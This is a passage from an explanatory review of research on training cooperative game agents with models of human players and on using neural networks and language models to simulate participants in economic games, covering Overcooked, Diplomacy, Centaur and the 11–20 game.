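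These results leave out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game was cut short. In others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would happen. With all the games included, the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The paper reports p < 0.01 for the overall difference between the three agents in this larger set, but the test statistic it gives corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. Leaving out uncooperative people is reasonable for measuring teamwork, but it makes it harder to tell whether a clone can be trusted when a person deliberately blocks the agent, which hardly ever happens in the recordings of cooperative pairs.

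The clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the comparison agents always took the same route to serve a soup, even when someone was standing in the way. People could learn to keep clear but the proxy could not, so tests with the proxy underestimated how well these agents work with people. The clone used in training could not adapt either, so the clone-trained agent could not learn to take advantage of a partner who does. The Lucas critique therefore applies to models of partners as well as models of opponents.

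### How optimisation finds a clone's errors

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 plans, each of which would earn exactly 100 points with real people. With the clone, the plans' scores also average 100, but the clone's errors make them vary with a standard deviation of 10. The agent will choose the plan that scores best with the clone, typically about 125, but that plan will still earn 100 with people. If the agent can search through 10,000 such plans, the best score with the clone rises to nearly 140, while the score with people stays at 100.

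In a real game, some plans are better than others, so a mediocre plan with a large error in its favour can displace a good one. Reinforcement learning also tries situations that aren't in the recordings, where the clone's errors are likely to be largest, and returns to any that score well. A clone can drift into unfamiliar states on its own as its errors compound, and an agent that gains from those errors will steer it there.

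The clones in Overcooked sometimes repeated an action endlessly, such as walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place. An agent might have learned to exploit this artificial habit by standing its ground in a narrow passage until the clone did something else, but a person might wait for the agent to move.

Testing with a second clone catches only some of these errors. If the training clone turns left in some rare situation because of one odd game, a clone fitted to different games probably won't. But both clones had the same rule for getting unstuck, received the same description of the kitchen and could not learn during a game. An agent that exploits a weakness common to both will do well with the second clone and then do worse with people than the test suggested.

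### Partners trained without human recordings

Clones may have errors, so it may be better to train agents without them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each: one from before training, one from when it had reached half its final score, and the finished agent. They then trained a new agent with all 96 as partners.

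Agents that train separately settle on different habits, such as which way to go round a kitchen, and versions saved partway through training play like less skilled partners. The new agent has to cope with all of them. Training with partners of different skill was essential. When paired with a human proxy, the FCP agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with finished versions.

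Strouse and colleagues compared FCP with a clone-trained agent and with agents trained by self-play or in a population. They had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with all four kinds of agent. Teams with the FCP agent delivered the most soups overall, and in each kitchen they did at least as well as teams with any other agent. The clone-trained agent did better than the self-play agent, as Carroll and colleagues had also found, but only about as well as the population-trained agent.

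People also preferred the FCP agent to the clone-trained one, though this preference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). They preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-trained one even though the two delivered similar numbers of soups, so the score did not reflect everything that mattered to them.

Strouse and colleagues found two differences in behaviour that may help explain why FCP worked so well. The FCP agent used the two pots in a kitchen about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. It also spent more time moving in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it got stuck behind its partner less often.

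FCP works less well when people want something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to make tomato soup. The FCP agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. It gets little practice with such preferences because its training partners learned only to score points and will rarely act on them. Recordings of people who have these preferences could provide that practice.

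*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring and found that the people followed several different conventions. The most successful agent, CoMeDi, had trained with a varied set of partners and scored higher with these people than an expert human partner did.

### Generating new partners

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined human recordings with varied partners in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. Their method, GAMMA, fits a generative model to recorded games and draws a new partner from it for each training game.

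One network, the encoder, turns a recorded game into a style vector z of 16 numbers. Another, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from z and from what the player has seen and done so far. Training also keeps the distribution of these vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so the researchers can draw a new z from it and use the decoder as a partner with that style.

The recordings can come from people or from other agents. In the most successful version, Liang and colleagues trained the model first on 100,000 games between simulated agents and then on a small number of human games. They then sampled new vectors near the average vector of the human players.

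Eighty people played one-minute games with nine agents in Counter Circuit and in a harder kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where soups can be onion or tomato and a wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. These are the average scores for seven of the agents. MEP is a method like FCP that also rewards the simulated partners for differing from each other.

| The agent's training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
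|---|---|---|
| FCP partners | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generative model of FCP partners | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| MEP partners | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of MEP partners | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Human clone | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generative model of MEP partners, adapted to human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The agent that combined simulated and human games did best in both kitchens. The paper reports that this agent beat the strongest competing methods by 60% and 43%, but the leads calculated from the scores in the table are about 20% and 9%. In Multi-strategy Counter, its lead over the clone-trained agent was not statistically significant.

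A generative model trained only on human games scored higher than a single clone in one kitchen and lower in the other, so it was not clearly better. There may have been too few human games for it to learn much about how people differ, whereas researchers can generate as many games as they want with simulated agents.

The clone-trained agent also scored far higher than the FCP agent in both kitchens, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues found. Differences between the studies could explain this. Strouse and colleagues trained their agents for about ten times as many steps, used 96 FCP partners instead of 24, and fitted each clone to only half of five recorded games per kitchen. So neither study settles whether human recordings are better than simulated partners, and the result seems to depend heavily on how well researchers carry out each method.

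### When scores with a clone predict scores with people

Testing agents with people takes time and money, so researchers want to know when it is enough to test them with a human proxy, a model that copies human play. In the studies by Carroll and colleagues and by Strouse and colleagues, the agents ranked in mostly the same order with the proxy as with people. Liang and colleagues also found that agents trained with a generative model of simulated partners tended to score higher, both with a proxy and with people, than agents trained only with the simulated partners themselves.

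The proxy was much less reliable for agents trained with a clone. In Counter Circuit, the clone-trained agent ended up scoring about as well with a proxy as the agent that combined simulated and human games. With people, the clone-trained agent scored 53.5, while the combined agent scored 91.1. Liang and colleagues had expected this kind of problem and chose not to rely on proxy scores for clone-trained agents, which can exploit the measure.

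This suggests using a clone to compare agents that haven't trained with a similar clone, and testing the others with people. The evidence comes from only a few agents and kitchens, though. A more thorough study would rank perhaps 30 agents trained in different ways, once by how well they play with a clone and once by how well they play with people. It would then check whether the two rankings agree, separately for clone-trained agents and the rest.

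Researchers still rely on proxies. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports scores with them in all five original kitchens. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) introduces an imitation method called MIMIC and uses proxies to test whether its agents can stand in for people. In Cramped Room, MIMIC scored 151.8 with a proxy, against 115.8 for ordinary behavioural cloning. In Asymmetric Advantages, the scores were 227.6 and 215.8. MIMIC works better with the proxy, but this does not show that it acts more like a person. An agent could also raise the team's score by avoiding mistakes that people make, which would make it a worse copy.

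Even when an agent is tested with real people, the score may not show a change in how they play. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a study in which people who played repeatedly with an Overcooked agent delivered a growing share of the soups, while the team's score stayed flat. The agent could do most of the work alone, so who did what hardly affected the score. A clone that kept delivering the same share as in the first game would reproduce the team's score but not how people adapted.

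### Diplomacy: looking for good moves that people might make

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk or send messages. On each turn, everyone secretly writes an order for each of their units, then they reveal the orders together. A unit can hold its position, move, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. Only one player can win, but players can rarely do so without support from others.

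A player who controls 18 centres wins. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The average score is always one seventh, or about 14.3%.

A clone of human Diplomacy players predicts moves well but plays badly. A program that searches for the best move plays better but less like a person. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* combines the two with a method called piKL. For each player, it looks for the policy π that maximises

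u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) ).

Here u is the expected payoff and τ is the clone's policy. The divergence D is 0 if π is the same as τ, and grows as π moves away from it. The number λ sets how much this costs. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best choice is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( u(a) / λ ).

Suppose a player can either support a neighbour, for an expected score of 0.20, or attack them, for 0.25. The clone supports 80% of the time and attacks the other 20%.

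| λ | Chance of attacking | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (the clone) | 20% | 0.210 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.210 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 0.215 |
| 0.01 | 97% | 0.249 |
| 0 (payoff only) | 100% | 0.250 |

Always attacking has a divergence of log(1/0.2) = 1.61. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.161, which reduces its value from 0.25 to 0.089, much less than the 0.21 from copying the clone. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.016, so always attacking has a higher value than copying.

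In the real game, each player's best move depends on what the other six do. The program therefore takes up to 30 likely moves for each player from the clone, estimates the results with a network trained on human games, and updates all seven policies over many rounds. It then plays according to the average of its policies from those rounds.

With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against six copies of it. Compared with search without any penalty, λ = 0.001 kept the program a little closer to human play, which raised its score against clones by about 5% and its accuracy in predicting human orders by about 6%.

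The same idea helps in chess. Maia's developers found that adding search made its predictions less accurate, but the effect depends on how far the search can depart from Maia's own probabilities. Search raised the accuracy of the 1900 version from 53.2% to 54.3% when it gave those probabilities more weight, but lowered it to 52.4% when it gave them less.

### Why self-play can fail with more than two sides

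Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go without any human games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does, so a program that plays one doesn't need to know which mistakes people make.

Carroll and colleagues give an example of how this changes when the players cooperate. In their competitive game, a program chooses an option worth 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when a person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses an option worth 8 points with a perfect partner, but gets 1 when the person makes a mistake.

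Diplomacy is a competitive game, but its players have to cooperate. Suppose two neighbours could take a province from a third player if one attacked and the other supported the attack. They might have a convention that the western player attacks, or that the eastern player does. Either convention works if both players follow it, and neither player would gain by changing alone, so each convention is an equilibrium. Self-play may settle on the western convention while people use the eastern one. If the program then plays as the western neighbour and a person plays as the eastern one, both attack and neither supports, so the attack fails.

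Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play alone and found this contrast between two and seven players. DORA played 26 games of a two-player version against top human players. It won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% in 13 as France, usually the harder side.

In seven-player games, one DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent based on human games. This is below an equal share of 14.3%, but one SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. Even when both agents were DORAs from separate training runs, a single copy of one scored only 7.5% against six copies of the other, and 3.2% with the roles reversed. DORA had therefore learned to play well with copies of itself, and much of what it had learned did not help it with other players.

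A related agent that started from human games scored 36.3% when playing against six SearchBots, but only 3.2% against six DORAs. The human games seem to have guided its training towards conventions that human-like players share.

### A tournament with 62 people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then tested four agents with people: DORA, BRBot and two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus. BRBot had trained to get the highest possible score against six clones, like the clone-trained agent in Overcooked.

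Diplodocus extends piKL by treating the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the human clone. The higher a type's λ, the closer it stays to the clone and the less it prioritizes winning. Diplodocus itself plays with a very low λ because it is meant to win rather than imitate. It learned by self-play, with the penalty in place throughout training.

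The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Each agent played 50 games. The researchers had also measured each agent's score in games with a varied set of other programs, most of them based on human play:

| Agent | Assumption about other players in training | Score with other programs | Score with people | Rank among 43 participants |
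|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human-like, to varying degrees | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human-like, to varying degrees | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Exactly like the clone | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Like DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The ranking includes the four agents and the 39 people who played at least five games. It uses ratings that adjust for the strength of the opponents and the starting positions.

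BRBot scored well above an equal share and did better than most of the people, which shows that a clone can be useful even to an agent that relies on it completely. Tests with the programs also predicted the results with people fairly well, except that they underestimated BRBot.

Diplodocus was probably better than BRBot, but the tournament doesn't prove it. Their scores with people differ by only 3 or 4 percentage points, and each has a standard error of 4. The contractor running the tournament also ended the first 80 or so games too early. The stronger evidence is the gap of about 10 points in games with other programs, where the standard errors were only 1 point.

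Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot overfitted to the clone, which makes serious mistakes more often than people do. The penalty in piKL helps with this. Suppose the clone makes a disastrous move 5% of the time, and the move lowers the player's expected score by 0.5. With λ = 0.1, piKL multiplies the move's weight by e⁻⁵, and the chance of playing it falls to about 0.04%. A habit that lowers the score by only 0.01 loses about 10% of its weight, so it mostly survives. An agent that trains with piKL players can still learn people's ordinary habits, but it can't rely on the players making serious mistakes.

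Three Diplomacy experts also reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but they disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called "exceptional" and another called "very weak". Two rated BRBot's ability to cooperate as poor. The third noticed that it offered support to all the other players at once, so they couldn't tell from its offers whose side it was on. This would have been a good way to exploit the clones if they responded to each offer separately, but nobody has tested whether that is why BRBot does it.

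### Useful models of no one in particular

An agent's success with people shows that the model it trained with was good enough for that purpose, but not that the model describes people accurately, let alone any one person. A third of the partners in FCP were untrained and would be very poor copies of a human player, yet practising with them helped the agent work with people.

Carroll and colleagues considered whether their clone had helped for a similar reason, because it played more randomly than a self-play partner and so prepared the agent for more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population hadn't worked as well. But their population had only three agents, and FCP's later success makes the explanation more plausible.

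Suppose half of all players always go clockwise round Coordination Ring and the other half always go anticlockwise. A clone that picks a direction at random for each lap describes none of them, like the pooled model of the two penalty takers. But an agent that trains with this clone will learn to watch which way its partner is going and go the same way, which works with everyone. The clone only has to teach the agent the right responses, much as the simulator in the automated search for psychological theories only had to be right about the differences between the theories.

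Diplodocus's model also uses player types chosen for convenience rather than copied from real individuals. The types differ only in how closely they follow the average human policy, so the model can't represent two equally strong players who prefer different allies. The model leaves out most serious mistakes, which a model of one person would need to include.

GAMMA's style vectors could in principle represent individuals. In a preliminary experiment, Liang and colleagues tried giving an agent its partner's vector so that it could adjust to that partner. The agent learned faster at first but got worse as training continued. They didn't test whether a vector from one person's early games predicts how that person plays later.

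Researchers could test personal clones by fitting one to each of two people, training an agent with each clone, and having both people play with both agents. If each person scored higher with the agent trained on their own clone, the clones would have captured something personal that matters for teamwork. The two people should play with the agents in different orders, because they would be learning as they played.

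## Neural networks and language models in place of participants in strategic games

In many laboratory games, two strangers each make a single choice and never meet again, so they can't watch each other and adjust as partners in Overcooked and opponents in Diplomacy can. Economists use these games to study how people reason about someone they know nothing about. If a model could predict the choices from the rules alone, researchers could try out an experiment before recruiting participants, or perhaps do without them.

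### Steps of reasoning and noise

In this game, you choose a row and the other player chooses a column at the same time:

| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | You get 40, they get 10 | You get 10, they get 20 |
| **You choose B** | You get 20, they get 10 | You get 20, they get 30 |

The other player always does better with D, and your best reply to D is B, so B and D form the only Nash equilibrium. But many people would choose A, perhaps because of the 40.

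Level-k models explain this by assuming that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses A, the best reply to a level-0 player, because it averages 25 points and B averages 20. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, who would choose D, and so chooses B.

People also make mistakes, especially when a mistake costs little. Quantal response models this with the formula

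p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[u(A) − u(B)])),

where u is the expected payoff and λ is the player's precision. If λ is 0, the player tosses a coin, and if λ is very large, the player almost always picks the better option. With λ = 0.2, a level-1 player chooses A 73% of the time. A level-2 player who allows for such mistakes expects D 95% of the time, and chooses A only 15% of the time.

If 20% of people are at level 0, 50% at level 1 and 30% at level 2, they will choose A 51% of the time overall. A model of these people can try to match this average, the spread (how much people differ), or the individual (how one particular person plays). The spread can't be inferred from the average, since a population of coin-tossers would choose A nearly as often. In a game with two options, studying the spread takes several choices per person, because a single choice from each can't distinguish a mix of the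 three levels from coin-tossing.

### Predicting choices in new games

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared five models of this kind with Nash equilibrium. They combined ten published data sets, containing 13,863 choices in 142 games, and repeatedly fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and tested it on the rest.

In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave a probability of 0 to an action that at least one person chose, which makes the likelihood 0. The researchers therefore assumed that equilibrium players sometimes choose at random. Even with this change, equilibrium predicted worse than each of the five behavioural models on eight of the ten data sets.

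Quantal level-k, which combines limited steps of reasoning with noisy choices, was the best model overall. However, its best-fitting parameter values didn't make sense as descriptions of how people think, and a version with fewer parameters predicted better.

The cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player replies to a mixture of all the lower levels, had a similar problem. Its inventors had recommended an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, but Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated between 0.51 and 0.59. In the version they fitted, this would mean more than half of players choose at random. It seems more likely that the fit counted behaviour the model couldn't explain as level 0.

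### A neural network trained on 2,416 games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected far more data for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They generated 1,208 games with two options for each player and payoffs from 1 to 50, and counted each game twice, once from each player's side. Online, 4,673 people made 93,460 choices, about 20 each. Participants faced a new opponent every time and saw no results until the end, so they had little chance to learn.

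The researchers trained a neural network to predict the share of people who chose each option from the eight payoffs alone. They then scored the other models by completeness, which is 0% for always predicting an even split and 100% for matching the network. The typical errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report:

| Model | Completeness | Typical error, in percentage points |
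|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0% | 30 |
| Nash equilibrium | 24% | 40 |
| Level 1, with noise and risk aversion | 82% | 15 |
| The same at level 2, with noise that depends on the game | 96% | 10 |
| Neural network | 100% | 9 |

Nash equilibrium has a larger error than always predicting 50%. It still scores 24% because Zhu and colleagues measured only how well its predictions tracked the differences between games.

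The network's predictions may be nearly as accurate as possible for games like these. Each observed share comes from only about 39 choices, so even a model that used the true probabilities would typically miss it by 6 or 7 percentage points.

#### How complexity enters

Using a second network to set the amount of noise for each game closed most of the gap between the level-k models and the network. People consistently choose the better option in some games and are closer to guessing in others, even when the difference in expected payoff is the same.

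To find out what makes a game hard, Zhu and colleagues related the estimated noise to features of the payoffs. Choices were noisier when the game needed more steps of reasoning, when the payoffs varied more, and when the player's highest possible payoff was large compared with the opponent's. They were less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff.

Another feature measures how hard two options are to compare. In the example game, A is 20 points better than B against C and 10 points worse against D. The average size of these differences is 15, and subtracting A's average advantage of 5 gives an "excess dissimilarity" of 10. If A were 5 points better against both C and D, the excess would be 0 and the choice would be easy.

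These features explained about a third of the variation in noise. In a second experiment, with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, players took longer and felt less certain in games that were more complex according to these features, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). The level-2 model with game-dependent noise predicted choices in the new games about as accurately as before.

A new payoff table changes the rules, so the models passed an intervention test for average behavior. But the new games came from the same generator as the earlier ones and looked the same on the screen. The models also have no input identifying the player, because the researchers were interested in differences between games rather than between people.

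### Centaur and the participant's history

Unlike the network, which can take in only a table of eight payoffs, Centaur can take in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. Its developers turned 160 psychology experiments into text, including the instructions, each person's choices and the feedback. The collection, called Psych-101, has 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on this text with low-rank adapters, like those used for the chess players. The adapters added only 0.15% to the model's parameters. During training, the developers scored the model only on its predictions of people's responses.

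*Centaur* reports the following average negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better:

| Test data | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

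In the first row, Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the response a person made, and the specialised models gave 57%.

#### An identity code made of earlier choices

Centaur has no label or style vector for the participant, but its prompt contains everything that person has done so far in the experiment. This history can work as an identity code. Suppose half of all participants repeat their previous choice 90% of the time and the other half repeat it 50% of the time. Before seeing any choices, the best prediction is a 70% chance of repeating. After three repeats in a row, the probability that this person is a habitual repeater is

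0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) = 85%,

and the predicted chance of another repeat rises to 84%.

Psychologists normally fit a specialised model's parameters to each person separately, then test it on that person's other choices. Namazova and colleagues point out that testing on new people, as Centaur's developers did, puts these models at a disadvantage. Some of Centaur's lead may therefore come from inferring what kind of person it is predicting rather than from a better account of how people make decisions.

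In a free-running simulation, the history contains Centaur's own choices. A simulated participant starts with no particular identity, and its first few random choices determine what kind of person the model goes on to imitate. In the example, a perfect model would become a habitual repeater in half of its runs and repeat half the time in the others, which would reproduce the spread across people without any input identifying them. The developers found a similar pattern in a task that separates two ways of learning. Some simulated participants only repeated choices that had been rewarded, some planned ahead, and others mixed the two, as people do.

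But if the model gives slightly too much weight to a few repeated choices, it will repeat more often, which adds to the evidence that it is imitating someone who repeats choices. This might explain why Centaur chose the same option to the end in some runs of the reversal task.

#### Criticisms and replies

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that two systems can produce the same behaviour through entirely different mechanisms, so matching people's responses doesn't show that Centaur thinks as they do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) questions whether prediction can serve as explanation. The level-k models had this problem, since they predicted well with parameter values that made little sense.

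A model can stand in for participants without explaining their behaviour. Namazova and colleagues compare such a model to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures without modelling how proteins fold. They object to Centaur mainly because its simulated behaviour differs from people's. The mechanism still matters when an experiment changes, as it did for the two clones of the penalty taker when the goalkeeper changed.

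Centaur may also rely on shortcuts, such as predicting someone's next choice from the last few while making little use of the instructions. Researchers could check this by keeping the recorded choices but rewriting the instructions to tell participants to avoid points instead of collecting them. If the predictions stayed the same, Centaur would not be using the instructions.

Centaur's developers don't seem to have published a detailed reply. They anticipated part of the criticism in their original paper, where they called free-running simulation a much stronger test than prediction and reported three such tests. In one, Centaur guessed how others would play four economic games. It was right 64% of the time about people but only 35% about an artificial player, and the people in the original study showed a similar difference. The developers also present Centaur as a tool for developing theories.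 The success of the automated search for theories of choice, in which Centaur replaced the participants, supports this use.

### Asking a language model to play the 11–20 game

Fine-tuning requires human data. Many researchers instead give an ordinary language model the instructions of an experiment and treat its answers as if they came from people. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested this with the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

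Asking for 20 is the obvious choice. If you expect the other player to do that, you should ask for 19 and receive 39. If you expect 19, you should ask for 18, and so on. The number a player asks for therefore shows how many steps ahead they are thinking.

In equilibrium, every number that players ask for must earn the same on average, and asking for 20 always earns 20. Asking for 19 earns an average of 19 + 20 × P(20), where P(20) is the chance that the other player asks for 20. This equals 20 if P(20) is 5%. By the same reasoning, players ask for 19, 18, 17 and 16 with probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. They ask for 15 the remaining 25% of the time, and never ask for less because that would earn less than 20 on average.

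The researchers ran 1,000 separate sessions with each of eight models and compared the answers with those of 108 people from the original experiment. People typically chose 17. The models tended to choose 19 or 20, except for GPT-3.5, whose answers varied even more than people's. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one.

Two variants of the game work as intervention tests. In the first, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. People chose 19 more often in this variant, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their choices and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12. In the second, every request below 20 costs the player the same amount. People's choices hardly changed, but those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet shifted markedly.

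To make the models' answers more like people's, Gao and colleagues gave them the age, gender, income and other details of 143 real participants, but the answers became no more varied. Translating the instructions into Chinese changed how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played, although the rules were the same. Centaur's answers were varied but still didn't match people's. Only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on answers from the people it was compared with produced a distribution statistically indistinguishable from theirs.

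Models may also succeed in famous games partly because they have memorized them. The models could recite the instructions of the beauty contest 75% to 100% of the time, but could almost never recite those of the 11–20 game, which is much less well known.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models reason far better but aren't necessarily better stand-ins for human participants, because a stronger player can be less like a person. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, newer language models found their opponents' patterns sooner than people did.

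### A mixture of prompts

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, had more success with the same game. They didn't look for one prompt that would make GPT-4o play like people. They wrote several prompts that described different depths of strategic reasoning, then looked for the mixture that came closest to the original human data. If prompt j leads the model to choose action a with probability qⱼ(a), the mixture predicts

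q(a) = Σⱼ wⱼqⱼ(a),

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1. This is the structure of a level-k model, with a language model working out what each kind of player would do.

The researchers then tested the mixture on variants of the game. Prompts unrelated to strategy, such as historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types, sometimes matched the human data in one version but failed in others. The strategic prompts generalized better, reducing prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without special prompts in four new games that used numbers from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7.

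For their largest test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 games by varying the rules, and had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500 of them. Some games were cooperative and others were purely competitive. The mixture, which they had fixed months earlier, assigned people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the prompts, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium did.

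This is good evidence that simulated participants can predict first choices in unfamiliar games. But the earlier comparisons showed that the cognitive hierarchy model and Nash equilibrium are fairly easy to beat, and a quantal level-k model would have been a harder test. The study also had only about three people per game, too few to show whether the mixture matches the spread of people's choices in any one game. The experiments were preregistered, though both authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes software for such simulations.

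### Repeated games and the spread across people

In a repeated game, a model standing in for a person also has to react to earlier rounds. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with different temperatures, wordings and other settings, for a total of 360 combinations.

One of the games was the beauty contest, in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who starts from a guess of 50 reaches 33 after one step of reasoning and 22 after two. People's choices were spread over several of these levels of reasoning, with a mean of about 37. Each model concentrated on one or two numbers, and the largest model chose 44.44 almost every time. Raising the temperature mostly scattered the answers around the same number and didn't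 create different kinds of player.

The other game was a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players each have 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so a contribution helps the group but costs the person who makes it. People reduced their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, whereas the average simulated contribution rose slightly at every model size.

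Teo concludes that the models use a level of reasoning that fits the type of game and then keep to it. Some direct evidence supports this. When told the others' average contribution, the largest model adjusted its own about as strongly as people do. But it generally kept contributing as usual even in a round known to be the last, while people cut back.

The decline could also be missing because the simulated groups contained only copies of the same model. Suppose four players each give 10 tokens, then match what the other three gave on average in the round before. They will keep giving 10 forever. If one of them is replaced by someone who never gives anything, the other three will each give 6.7 tokens in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. A simulation with the wrong mix of players can therefore get the average wrong even if most of them react as people do. Putting single copies of the model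 into groups with real people would show which explanation is right.

Mixing models with different settings brought the spread closer to that of people. A relative measure of spread was 0.109 for a single setting, 0.179 for the mixture and 0.200 for people. Qwen 2.5 is an old and fairly small model, and Teo notes that larger models in another study did stop cooperating in the last round.

#### Newer models in a race game

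Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested newer models in a game about two companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company chooses Safe, which moves it forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5 and pays more. The race ends at a random time after at least five rounds, and the leader wins a prize of 100. But the leader may then lose everything, and this risk grows with its share of Unsafe choices. If the maximum risk is 60% and the leader chose Unsafe half the time, the risk is 30%.

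The researchers compared the models with 341 people from an earlier experiment. They sorted the people into four loose groups by how they played, then assigned each simulated player to the most similar group:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters | Catch-up players | Persistent players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 6% | 6% |
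| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 3% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0% |

Most of the models show too narrow a range of play. GPT-5.4-nano comes close to people in both its average and its mix of groups, but its variety may be mostly noise, with little resemblance to the differences between people. In a more detailed analysis of 340 people and 60 simulated players per model, 52% of its games matched none of the 11 common patterns, a higher share than for people or any other model. People's choices depended most on what the opponent had just done, while no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well.

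As in the public goods game, the models also played against copies of themselves, while the people played against opponents with different habits. This alone would make each model's games more alike, so the comparison probably makes the models' policies look narrower than they are.

### Reproducing the results of published experiments

Many experiments look for an effect, a difference in behaviour between two conditions. Asking a model to reproduce the effect therefore tests whether it can predict how an intervention changes average behaviour.

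In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) used simulated participants to test 45 hypotheses from 12 human studies. Later human research supported all 45 hypotheses. One is that people offer more money in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, than in the dictator game, where the other player can't reject it. They used ten models and four kinds of prompt: no description of the participant, an instruction to act as a human participant, demographic details, and a full life story. They simulated 6,588 participants with each combination of model and prompt.

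In 50% of the comparisons where the human study had found an effect, the simulation showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects that went in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice as large as the human ones.

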